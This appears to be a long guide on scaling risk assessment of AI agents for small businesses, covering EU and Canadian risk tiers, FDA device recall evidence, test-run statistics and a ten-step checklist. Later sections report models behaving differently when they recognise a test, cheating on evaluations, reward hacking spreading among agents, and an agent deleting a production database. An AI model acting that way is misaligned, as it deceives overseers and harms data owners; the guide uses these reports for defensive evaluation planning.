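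The shorter form no longer requires providers to list the countries where the system is available or summarise why it is not high-risk. They still have to state its purpose and which exemption they claim. A rejected applicant who looks up a system in the database may therefore learn that the provider calls its task "preparatory", but not why. The authorities can request the full assessment, so the change affects outside scrutiny more than official supervision.

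Smaller firms will be able to use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems. The Commission has yet to design the form, and outside assessors will have to accept it. All small and medium-sized firms can also use a simplified quality management system, previously available only to the very smallest. Some of the relief extends to a new category of "small mid-cap" firms, which, according to Orrick, have fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of no more than 150 million euros or a balance sheet total of no more than 129 million euros.

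This relief depends on the size of the firm, not on the harm its system could do. A company with ten staff could sell an applicant ranker to hundreds of employers. The Omnibus addresses this by still requiring small providers to meet the "degree of rigour" needed for a compliant system. It reduces the paperwork without formally lowering the standard of protection, but shorter documents may leave an assessor with less to check.

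### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has scored its own systems since 2019, under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Before using such a system, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has dozens of questions about the system, its data and the decision. These include how long the effects of a decision would last, whether they are reversible, and whether the system assists an official or replaces one.

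The answers produce a risk score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Each quarter of the scale corresponds to one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level.

| Level | Typical effect of a decision | Expert review | Human involvement | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | None | The system may decide alone. | None |
| II | Moderate, and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system may decide alone. | None |
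| III | High, and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision. | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high, and irreversible | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision. | The Treasury Board |

Departments also have to tell the public more at higher levels. At level II, the department has to tell people in plain language that it uses automation. At levels III and IV, it also has to publish a description of how the system works and how it supports the decision.

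A second group of questions covers safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for these can reduce the system's risk score by 15%. This would move a system that scored 54% from level III to level II, where the department could let it decide without a person. In the EU, safeguards don't lower a system's tier, because they don't change its purpose.

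The Canadian method comes closer than the EU's to measuring harm. It can assign different levels to two systems that help with the same kind of decision if one system's mistakes are easier to reverse, whereas the EU would put both in the high-risk tier unless one qualified for an exemption. But the Canadian method requires many more judgments, and somebody who wants a lower level can slightly understate the risk in several answers. The directive also usually doesn't cover the coding agent, however much data it could delete, because maintaining software involves no administrative decisions.

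For the shop, the scheme is useful mainly as an example of how to match scrutiny to risk. It links each level to specific safeguards, so a department knows what a higher score will require. Many company schemes only assign a label and leave staff to decide what "medium risk" means for their work.

### How often systems end up in the wrong tier

The EU and the Canadian government both rely on organisations to classify their own systems, and there is little evidence of how accurate those classifications are. The best-known figures for the EU come from appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI. In 2023, it applied the draft Act to 106 systems used in business. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%.

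The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%. The Commission had expected between 5% and 15% of all AI systems to be high-risk. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because appliedAI did not draw a random sample of the systems in use.

The 40% is how often people who had studied the draft law could not reach an answer. It is not an error rate, and no authority had ruled on the correct classifications. Many of the unclear cases involved employment or critical infrastructure, where the draft did not define the listed uses precisely. Lawmakers later added the exemptions in Article 6(3). The Commission's examples should settle some of the doubtful cases, but the exemptions could also create new ones, since a provider now has to decide whether a task is "preparatory" or "narrow". Somebody would have to classify the same 106 systems under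 the final rules to find out whether fewer are unclear.

Providers have a reason to resolve doubts in their own favour, since a high-risk classification is expensive and an exemption requires only a document and a registration. The threat of a fine discourages this, but authorities can't yet have much of a record of catching misclassified systems because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. A small team that buys recruitment software should therefore ask the supplier for its written assessment, not just its conclusion. The European Commission also encourages buyers to look up claimed exemptions in the EU database.

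Canada's rules are older than the EU's, but the evidence about them concerns missing assessments more than wrong scores. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 automated tools in the federal government. Departments had published fewer than 30 impact assessments by then, so the public could not check how they had scored most of the tools, or whether they had scored them at all. Some of the tools may not have required an assessment, because some make no decisions about anybody and the directive originally exempted systems from before April 2020.

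Having a second assessor answer the questionnaire separately could help correct wrong scores by revealing where the answers depend on opinion. To find missing assessments, someone outside the project has to list every system in use. Even a business with five staff can lose track of its systems, for example if an employee starts using the free version of a chatbot to screen job applicants.

### The case for tiers based on autonomy

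*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues for basing regulation on how long an agent acts without a person, at least for highly capable agents that could cause human extinction or a global catastrophe. The EU and others have used training computation as a sign of how dangerous a model might be. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami objects that a training threshold would miss the abilities that agents increasingly gain from computation after training, while they search for and compare plans.

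Regulators could count that later computation as well, but Osogami doubts this would work. The same amount of computation achieves different results with different models. Many copies of an agent may work on a problem in parallel, and an agent may reuse results that it or another agent worked out earlier, so it isn't clear where one calculation ends. Osogami would count actions instead, because a developer knows which actions an agent can take and the agent can record them.

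The proposal is based on the idea that developers can recognise and exclude single dangerous actions, but nobody can foresee the result of thousands of actions that an agent has chosen for their combined effect. In the simplest version, regulators would allow an agent to take a certain number of steps on its own once experience had shown that sequences one step shorter carried very low risk.

This would change the order of the three agents. The applicant ranker would face the lightest rules because it takes one step and hands its list to a person. The coding agent would face the strictest because it may work for hours and take hundreds of steps. This order reflects the danger to live data better than the AI Act's does, but it would not account for the harm to an applicant whom the ranker wrongly puts last.

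A rule based on autonomy would also miss harm from a single action. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups with one request. Osogami assumes that developers will have excluded such actions, but the team at PocketOS didn't know that its agent could take this one. At least for ordinary business agents, a separate rule for privileges would be needed, though Osogami has other agents in mind.

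Steps are also hard to count. If the shop agent looks up an order, issues a refund and sends a reply for each of 2,000 emails a month, it takes 6,000 actions a month. These could count as one sequence of 6,000 or as 2,000 sequences of three. The shop starts a new session for every email, which favours counting sequences of three, but the agent could misread the returns policy in the same way in every session. Osogami objects to counting computation because nobody can say where one run ends, and the same objection applies to counting steps.

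A provider could easily understate an agent's autonomy by adding approvals that nobody takes seriously. If an employee must click "yes" after every tenth action, the longest unsupervised sequence counts as ten steps, even if the employee reads nothing. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, most developers approved a plainly dangerous command, so an approval requirement is weak evidence of real supervision. A regulator would need the rejection rates and response times that IMDA recommends tracking, which are available only after the agent has been running for a while.

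The EU's approach avoids this problem. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but its tiers for AI systems do not depend on autonomy, and the European Commission states that a provider can't move a system out of the high-risk tier simply by requiring human involvement. Purpose is a crude measure of danger, but a provider must state it publicly to sell the product, which makes it harder to hide than how often people approve the system's actions without checking them.

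## Shortened review of medical devices in the United States

There is little direct evidence on whether AI agents given a short review cause more harm than those given a long one. Medical devices are the closest comparison. Since 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put new devices through either a shorter or a fuller review before sale, and its public records show which ones companies later recalled.

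### The two routes

The FDA sorts devices by risk. Low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, usually need no formal testing. A moderate-risk device, such as a powered wheelchair, normally takes the shorter route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. Its maker must show it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, known as the predicate, and often does so with laboratory tests alone. A high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, normally needs premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial and reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective.

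Even the shorter route, 510(k) clearance, is expensive. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of mostly young companies in which the average cost was $24 million for 510(k) clearance and $75 million for premarket approval.

Equivalence is also a limited claim. As *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains, it supports the conclusion that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be just as dangerous. Small differences can add up, because each cleared device can become the predicate for the next. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices. The FDA's website had no clinical data for any of the 11.

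### Which route recalled devices had taken

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought the fault could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through the 510(k) route, 21 (19%) had come through premarket approval, and eight had been exempt from review. The paper concluded that the regulatory process needed reform. In the same year, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended phasing out 510(k).

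The shorter route thus had nearly four times as many high-risk recalls, but it also handled far more devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of earlier research, quotes government figures for 2003 to 2007. The FDA evaluated 13,199 submissions for low- and moderate-risk devices through 510(k) and 217 original applications for premarket approval, a ratio of about 60 to one. The fuller route therefore had many more high-risk recalls per device. The recall and submission counts don't cover exactly the same period, but that can't explain such a large gap.

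Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) did the comparison properly in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* by taking every device that reached the market from 2008 to 2017 and following it until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled for the most serious hazards | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
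| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

Devices that went through shortened review made up 97% of recalled devices, but also 99% of all devices. After adjusting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the risk of any recall, and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind, as devices that went through shortened review.

The FDA reserves full review for the riskier devices, so it can be useful even if those devices are recalled more often. Suppose 60% of high-risk devices would be recalled after a short review, and full review cut this to 30%. Full review would have prevented half of the recalls, but the devices that went through it would still be recalled more than twice as often as the wheelchairs. High-risk devices are also more likely to have follow-up studies after approval, which can uncover faults that would go unnoticed in other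 products.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Maisel notes in *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* that companies may recall a device when the chance of a malfunction or injury is below 1%. Dubin and colleagues point out that a metal hip implant from DePuy, recalled in the middle severity class, did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler recalled in the most serious class. The maker of Essure, a sterilisation implant, withdrew it from the market without a formal recall, so recall counts would not include it.

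### Devices based on recalled predecessors

US rules let a company use a device as a predicate even after the device has been recalled for the most serious hazards. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) identified the predicates of 127 devices that had such recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of these devices, 56 (44%) had a predicate that had also been recalled for the most serious hazards.

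Like Zuckerman's 71%, the 44% is weak evidence on its own because it describes only recalled devices. But Kadakia and colleagues also compared devices that had such predicates with matched controls, and found 6.4 times the risk of a later recall for the most serious hazards. All these devices went through the shortened review, so the practice of sending riskier devices to full review can't explain the result. Some kinds of device may be hard to make safe whichever predicate the company cites, and matching may not have removed all of that difference. Even so, a predicate's record seems to be a useful warning about new devices that cite it.

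### Recalls of AI devices

Nearly all medical devices that use AI were also cleared through 510(k). In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 (6.3%). They counted each pairing of a recall with a device as one event, for a total of 182. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these.

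Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. Those 79 events involved roughly 30 devices, about 3.4% of all the devices. The 43.4% figure is inflated because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

Recall rates by device age are a better guide. In Maisel's analysis of devices cleared through 510(k) from 2003 to 2009, 1.6% were recalled within one year and 7.4% within five. The figures for AI devices are 3.4% and 8.2%. AI devices therefore seem to be recalled earlier, but not much more often over five years. The comparison is rough because the two groups come from different decades and contain different kinds of product.

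Devices had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) if the company had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on existing patient data or new patients. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for how many units were in use. That could matter, because a fault is more likely to be noticed in a widely used product. Devices from publicly traded companies, which made 98.7% of the recalled units, had 5.9 times the odds of a recall.

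A June 2026 follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues), found weaker evidence that validation helps. It covered 903 devices from the same FDA list, 43 of which had recalls. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without. Most of this threefold difference disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical device, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and both estimates were very uncertain.

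However, the adjustment may hide part of the benefit of clinical studies. Ren and colleagues also controlled for problems that users and manufacturers reported after the devices went on sale, and clinical studies may prevent recalls by catching such problems early. The true effect could lie anywhere between the two results, or there could be no effect.

Hardware made a clearer difference to recall rates, which were 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. Reported problems with how people used a device were another warning sign, as 12 of the 31 devices with such reports were recalled.

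In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool that predicts recalls, the strongest predictor was the number of patients in clinical trials. Its developers used Lee and colleagues' dataset, so this is not independent confirmation.

### What a fair comparison would need

To measure the benefit of the fuller review, researchers would have to randomly assign similar devices to the two routes, monitor both groups equally closely, and count injuries per use instead of recalls. The FDA is unlikely to run this experiment on high-risk devices like pacemakers.

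Rogers comes closest to measuring how shortened review affects safety. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower risk class, as it did with some soft contact lenses in 1994, and companies find the timing hard to predict. Rogers compared types that moved with similar types that did not. Serious adverse events rose after types moved from the high-risk to the moderate-risk class, where 510(k) replaces premarket approval, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

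These findings are weak reassurance. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) describes an earlier version of the results, in which hospitalisations linked to the devices rose but deaths and life-threatening events did not. Fiedler, a Brookings economist, summed up the evidence on adverse events as "Mixed signs, somewhat noisy" in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. The FDA also chose which types of device to move, so the findings apply to devices that already had a long record. Rogers concludes that easing review is safer once people understand how a type of device fails, and can raise the risk before then.

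A comparison between Europe and the United States supports fuller review. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) compared devices approved first in the European Union, where the rules then generally required less clinical evidence, with devices approved first in the United States. According to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Safety Issues Compared for Devices First Approved in Europe*, 27% of the Europe-first devices had a safety alert or recall, against 14% of the others. The adjusted risk was 2.9 times as high. However, companies may have launched their more experimental devices in Europe, which would explain some of the gap.

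Full review also has limits, because a longer analysis before launch can't find a fault that takes years of use to appear. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) followed 193 devices with premarket approval. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35.2% of them had serious recalls, typically 2.6 years after approval. The main clinical studies had typically followed patients for six to nine months, and most features of those studies did not predict which devices would have a serious recall.

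### What carries over to AI agents

Small teams also rely on similarity to earlier systems. A supplier may tell the shop that hundreds of other shops use the same agent, or the staff may reason that this month's version is last month's with one more tool. Both arguments depend on the quality of the evidence about the earlier system. The shop should ask what went wrong with that system and who would have noticed, because an agent may have no reported faults simply because nobody checks it.

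Small changes can also add up in an agent. Suppose the shop's first version only drafted replies, the second sent them, the third issued refunds and the fourth could edit the address on an order. Each version is similar to the one before, but the fourth could give a customer's details to a stranger, which the first could not. The shop should compare each new version with the last one it analysed in full, rather than the last one it used.

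Changes after approval are a concern even for devices that went through full review. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* counted 10,766 later modifications to 373 such devices, an average of about 29 each, and found more recalls among the devices with more modifications. Some of the modifications may have been repairs, so they didn't necessarily cause the recalls. An agent can change more easily than an implant, because its supplier can replace the underlying model overnight.

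The lack of tests in real use also carries over to AI agents. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the extent of the problem among medical devices in its title. A supplier's tests on tidy sample emails don't show how an agent will handle an angry customer who writes about two orders at once in a mixture of languages.

The recall rates don't apply to the shop's agent, because manufacturing faults caused 28.8% of the recalls in Maisel's analysis and software isn't manufactured. The shop also needs only minutes to switch its agent back to drafting replies, while a patient with a faulty hip implant may need surgery. This makes it more reasonable for the shop to learn from use, provided somebody is watching the agent and the early mistakes are small.

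The device studies also can't show whether an afternoon of analysis is enough for a small team, because even the shorter route costs millions of dollars. The best evidence for shorter review comes from mature products, and language-model agents are not mature. In the shop, the payment service's refund limit is the one mature component, because spending limits are an old technology that fails in familiar ways.

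## How many test runs are enough

A small team has no recall statistics for its agent, but it can try the agent on test emails before any customer depends on it. The team has to decide how many tests to run. European Union regulators have the same problem on a much larger scale, because they can require developers of the most advanced AI models to test those models for serious risks.

### Suitable, necessary and balanced tests

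Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, ask how much testing a regulator can justify. Their article in *Science* grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. They wrote in a personal capacity, though several work for the Commission. The question has become more practical since the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* came into force on 10 August 2026. The act sets out how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and how providers must give it access.

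EU law requires a regulator's demands to be proportionate, and Mougan and colleagues break this requirement down into three conditions. A test is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of information about the risk. It is necessary if no other test provides as much information with less burden. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. Burden includes the time, computing power and staff a test takes, and how much it intrudes on the business, for example by interrupting a service.

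The article concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, so it creates no duties for a shop that rents one. The shop also doesn't need to find out whether its model could help with a large cyberattack. But it can apply the same three conditions to its own tests, and it can easily use the four marks of a suitable test.

| Mark | What it requires | How a test of the shop agent could fall short |
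|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The test reflects real conditions. | Staff write tidy emails, each with one request and the right order number. |
| Sensitive | The result changes when the system gets better or worse. | All the emails are so easy that every version of the agent passes. |
| Specific | The test concerns the risk in question. | Staff grade spelling and politeness when they are worried about refunds. |
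| Rigorous | The measurement is valid and repeatable. | Nobody has defined a failure, so two employees grade the same reply differently. |

The shop has to compare tests to decide which are necessary. Suppose it wants to test refunds on 100 emails. Staff could invent the emails and check each refund by hand, which might take five hours. They could instead use 100 of last year's emails, whose correct refunds they already know, and have software check the agent's refunds against them. That might take two hours and would be more realistic, so the invented emails are unnecessary. If staff also read all 100 replies, the test might take six hours, but they would find wrong promises as well as wrong refunds.

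Mougan and colleagues show such choices on a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each testing method is a curve, because running it on more cases reveals more but adds burden. The best available tests form the frontier, where no other test gives the same information with less burden. Both tests with old emails could be on the shop's frontier, but the one with invented emails would not be.

Balancing means choosing a point on the frontier. Mougan and colleagues would consider how dangerous the model seems, how confident evaluators are in that estimate, how large the provider is and whether it caused its own constraints. If the shop insists on launching its agent the week before Christmas, the resulting lack of time does little to justify testing less. They offer no formula for this choice and call weighing information against burden an open challenge. The shop's choice is easier, at least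 for refunds, because it can measure both the harm and the cost of testing in euros.

### Starting with cheap tests

Mougan and colleagues suggest testing in stages. Evaluators begin with tests that need few resources, such as multiple-choice questions, and move on to longer, more realistic tasks if the results are unclear or worrying. They stop when they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

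The article's example is an attacker who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three benchmarks, gives the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require only HonestCyberEval at first and add the others if it saw signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues give no figures for what each benchmark costs or how much information it provides, so the example doesn't show how much a staged approach would save.

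The shop has to adapt this idea. HonestCyberEval makes it easy for a model to do the dangerous thing, but the shop wants its agent to pass, and a pass on easy customer emails means little. A better cheap test would make mistakes likely. Staff could write 20 awkward emails, for example from customers who plead for a refund a day after the returns period ended, or who mix up two orders. If the agent handles those well, it will probably cope with most ordinary mail, and the shop can move on to a larger random sample. If it doesn't, staff will know within an hour and can fix the agent before paying for more tests.

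### What 300 clean runs show

If the agent handles a random sample of emails without a failure, its true failure rate may still be above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one email. It gets one email right with probability 1 − p, and n independent emails right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

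(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and therefore:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, but only for series of more than 30 patients. For shorter series, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten clean runs, the failure rate could be as high as 26% by this formula, compared with 30% by the rule of three.

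After 300 test runs without a failure, the shop agent could still fail on up to about 1% of emails, or 20 out of 2,000 a month. If each failure costs at most one 50-euro refund, the shop could lose up to about 1,000 euros a month.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Bad cases a month | Monthly loss with a 50-euro limit | Monthly loss with a 25-euro limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 | 3,000 euros | 1,500 euros |
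| 300 | 1% | 20 | 1,000 euros | 500 euros |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10 | 500 euros | 250 euros |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 50 euros | 25 euros |

The shop would need about 6,000 clean runs to get the bound down to one bad case a month. Halving the refund limit would immediately halve the possible loss, which is as much as the shop would gain from 300 more clean runs. But customers owed between 25 and 50 euros would then have to wait for a member of staff.

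The shop can also get more from the same number of runs by testing emails that ask for a refund. Suppose these make up 200 of the 2,000 monthly emails. If the shop tests 300 refund requests and all go well, the 1% bound applies to 200 emails a month instead of 2,000, which means at most two bad refunds a month. This works only if the agent never refunds customers who haven't asked, so the software should block such refunds or staff should test some other emails too.

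A small sample can rule out frequent failures. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients in a row receive the drug with an additional treatment and keep their hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing damage with the treatment is below 31%. Similarly, 30 runs are enough for the shop to find out whether its agent gets one in five refunds wrong, but not whether it gets one in a hundred wrong.

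The formula changes if a run fails. With one failure in 300 runs, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, or 32 bad cases a month. The staff would presumably fix the fault, but they can't then drop the failed run and treat the other 299 as a test with no failures, because those runs tested the agent before the repair.

### When another batch is worth its cost

The upper bound can be much higher than the rate we should expect. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule of three allows a rate of up to 1.8%. But doctors already know that the old substance caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Starting from that knowledge, Winkler and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.022% for the new one,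 about 80 times lower than the bound. They advise people deciding whether to run more trials to use everything they know about the rate, not just a worst case.

With such an estimate, the shop can turn the economic test for another hour of review into a stopping rule for test runs. It should run another batch as long as the expected loss averted exceeds the cost:

chance that the batch finds a fault × loss the fault would otherwise cause > cost of the batch

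In the example below, the shop thinks its agent may have one fault, which would cause a wrong refund in 1% of emails. Three of the inputs are guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent has the fault | 20% | **Guess** |
| Time before staff would notice it in use | Two months | **Guess** |
| Cost of 100 test runs | 50 euros | **Guess**: an hour of staff time and 10 euros in model fees |
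| Emails a month | 2,000 | The shop's records |
| Loss per wrong refund | 50 euros | The payment service's limit |

The fault would cause 20 wrong refunds a month for two months, so missing it would cost 2,000 euros. If the fault exists, 100 runs have a 63% chance of revealing it, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The chance that it exists is 20%, so the first batch has a 0.20 × 0.63 ≈ 13% chance of finding it. If the batch finds no fault, the chance that one exists falls to 8.4% by Bayes' rule.

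| Batch of 100 runs | Chance that the fault exists | Chance that the batch finds it | Expected loss averted | Worth 50 euros? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12.7% | 254 euros | Yes |
| 2, if batch 1 is clean | 8.4% | 5.3% | 106 euros | Yes |
| 3, if batch 2 is clean | 3.2% | 2.1% | 41 euros | No |

The shop should stop after 200 clean runs. The starting figure of 20% is the hardest input to defend, but the answer is not very sensitive to it. The shop would have stopped after 100 runs if it had started from 5%, and after 400 if it had started from 50%.

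The Monday check of 50 replies would shorten the two months. If staff recognise a wrong refund when they see one, they have about a 39% chance each week of catching this fault, and would catch it in two and a half weeks on average. That lowers the expected loss from 2,000 euros to about 580. The first batch of tests would then prevent 74 euros of losses and the second only 31, so the shop could stop after 100 runs.

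Under the stricter test of gross disproportion, with a factor of three and the inputs in the table, the shop would run a third batch but not a fourth.

A bound of one bad case a month would take 6,000 runs. At the guessed price, these would cost 3,000 euros, as much as one wrong refund every month for five years, which is too much to spend on preventing wrong refunds. A rare fault that revealed customers' addresses would do more harm, but 100 runs would have only a 5% chance of finding a fault that affected one email in 2,000. The limit of one order per session protects customers from such faults better than testing does.

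### Where the arithmetic fails

The rule of three assumes that the test emails are a random sample of the mail the agent will receive. A sample from December, when customers ask about late parcels, would be a poor guide to January, when they return presents. The shop should draw its 300 emails from a whole year. Even then, the sample will contain nothing about a product the shop starts selling next month.

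A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment designed to tempt Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying it was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The post calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single, rather artificial task. Still, the shop can easily keep the word "test" out of its subject lines and invented customer names.

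A test run can fail without anyone noticing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects when a study reports none. If an employee misses half of the agent's mistakes, 300 apparently clean runs allow a failure rate of up to 2%, not 1%.

The agent can also pass for the wrong reason. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so a model may seem to have solved a hard task when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that such results may not generalise beyond the test. The shop's agent could have a simpler version of this problem without cheating. If it refused every refund, it would get a perfect score on a test that counted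 only refunds issued wrongly. The sample therefore has to include customers who are owed money, and staff have to count a wrongful refusal as a failure.

The formula also holds only if the runs are independent. Suppose the shop makes 300 test emails by changing the names and products in 30 templates. If the agent handles all ten versions of a template in the same way, the shop has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Failures can also cluster in real use. An agent that misreads the rule on late parcels might make no mistakes for months and then make 100 in the week of a postal strike.

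Agents that see each other's work can fail together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The shop agent starts a new session for each email, so a mistake in one session usually doesn't cause mistakes in others. But if staff gave it a file of past refunds to use as examples, one wrong refund could lead to many more, and tests using a file without errors would not reveal this.

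Adaptive attackers look for cases where the agent fails, so its failure rate on ordinary mail does not limit how often they succeed.

### A new model needs new tests

All the runs used to calculate a bound must come from the same model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, shows how much models can differ. For 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks, one of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which each model cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

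In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
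| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and rates vary widely even among models from the same developer, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. If the shop's supplier switched models, the agent could behave very differently even with the same instructions, tools and refund limit.

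These rates don't predict how often the shop agent would issue a wrong refund, because Gray Swan's scenarios, unlike the shop's emails, are designed to reveal cheating. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly chance, though chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection. A shop therefore still needs to run its own tests, even if it chooses the model with the lowest cheating rate.

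The number of clean runs, n, goes back to zero whenever staff change the model, rewrite the agent's instructions or give it a new tool. A new model resets the count even if it scores better on every public benchmark. If the shop cites its test results in a safety case, it should record which version of the model and instructions produced them.

Repeating the tests takes less work than the first round because staff already have the emails and the right answers. But if they adjusted the agent's instructions until it passed those emails, another clean result would partly reflect the adjustments, so some of the emails should be new each time.

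The old results still have some value. If several versions in a row have passed, the shop might reasonably put the chance of a fault in the next one at 10% instead of 20%. With the other inputs unchanged, the first batch of 100 runs would avert about 127 euros in expected losses and still be worth running. The second would avert just under 50 euros, almost exactly what it costs.

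## How a small team can scale its scrutiny

A team that has to repeat its tests whenever the model changes needs a short procedure. The ten steps below start with what the agent can access, because the team doesn't have to analyse or test permissions it has already removed.

1. List what the credentials reach. Log in with each password or key the agent will use, and write down what it can read, change, delete, spend or send. Search the files the agent can open for other passwords and keys, and add what those reach.
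2. Name the worst single action on the list. Ask who would suffer and whether anyone could undo the harm.
3. Remove or cap access. Withdraw every permission the job doesn't need, and have software outside the agent limit the rest. Then name the worst action again, and continue until the business and its customers could recover from it.
4. Screen for data theft by asking whether the agent combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Meta's Rule of Two extends the check to harmful actions.
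5. Sort the remaining actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need approval and those closed to it.
6. Attempt each forbidden action to test the limits, then try the agent on ordinary and awkward tasks.
7. Write one page with the main claims, the evidence for each, what would disprove it, and who accepts the remaining risk.
8. Release the agent in stages, starting with the fewest powers.
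9. Give a named person the job of reviewing the logs on a fixed day.
10. List the changes that will reopen the analysis.

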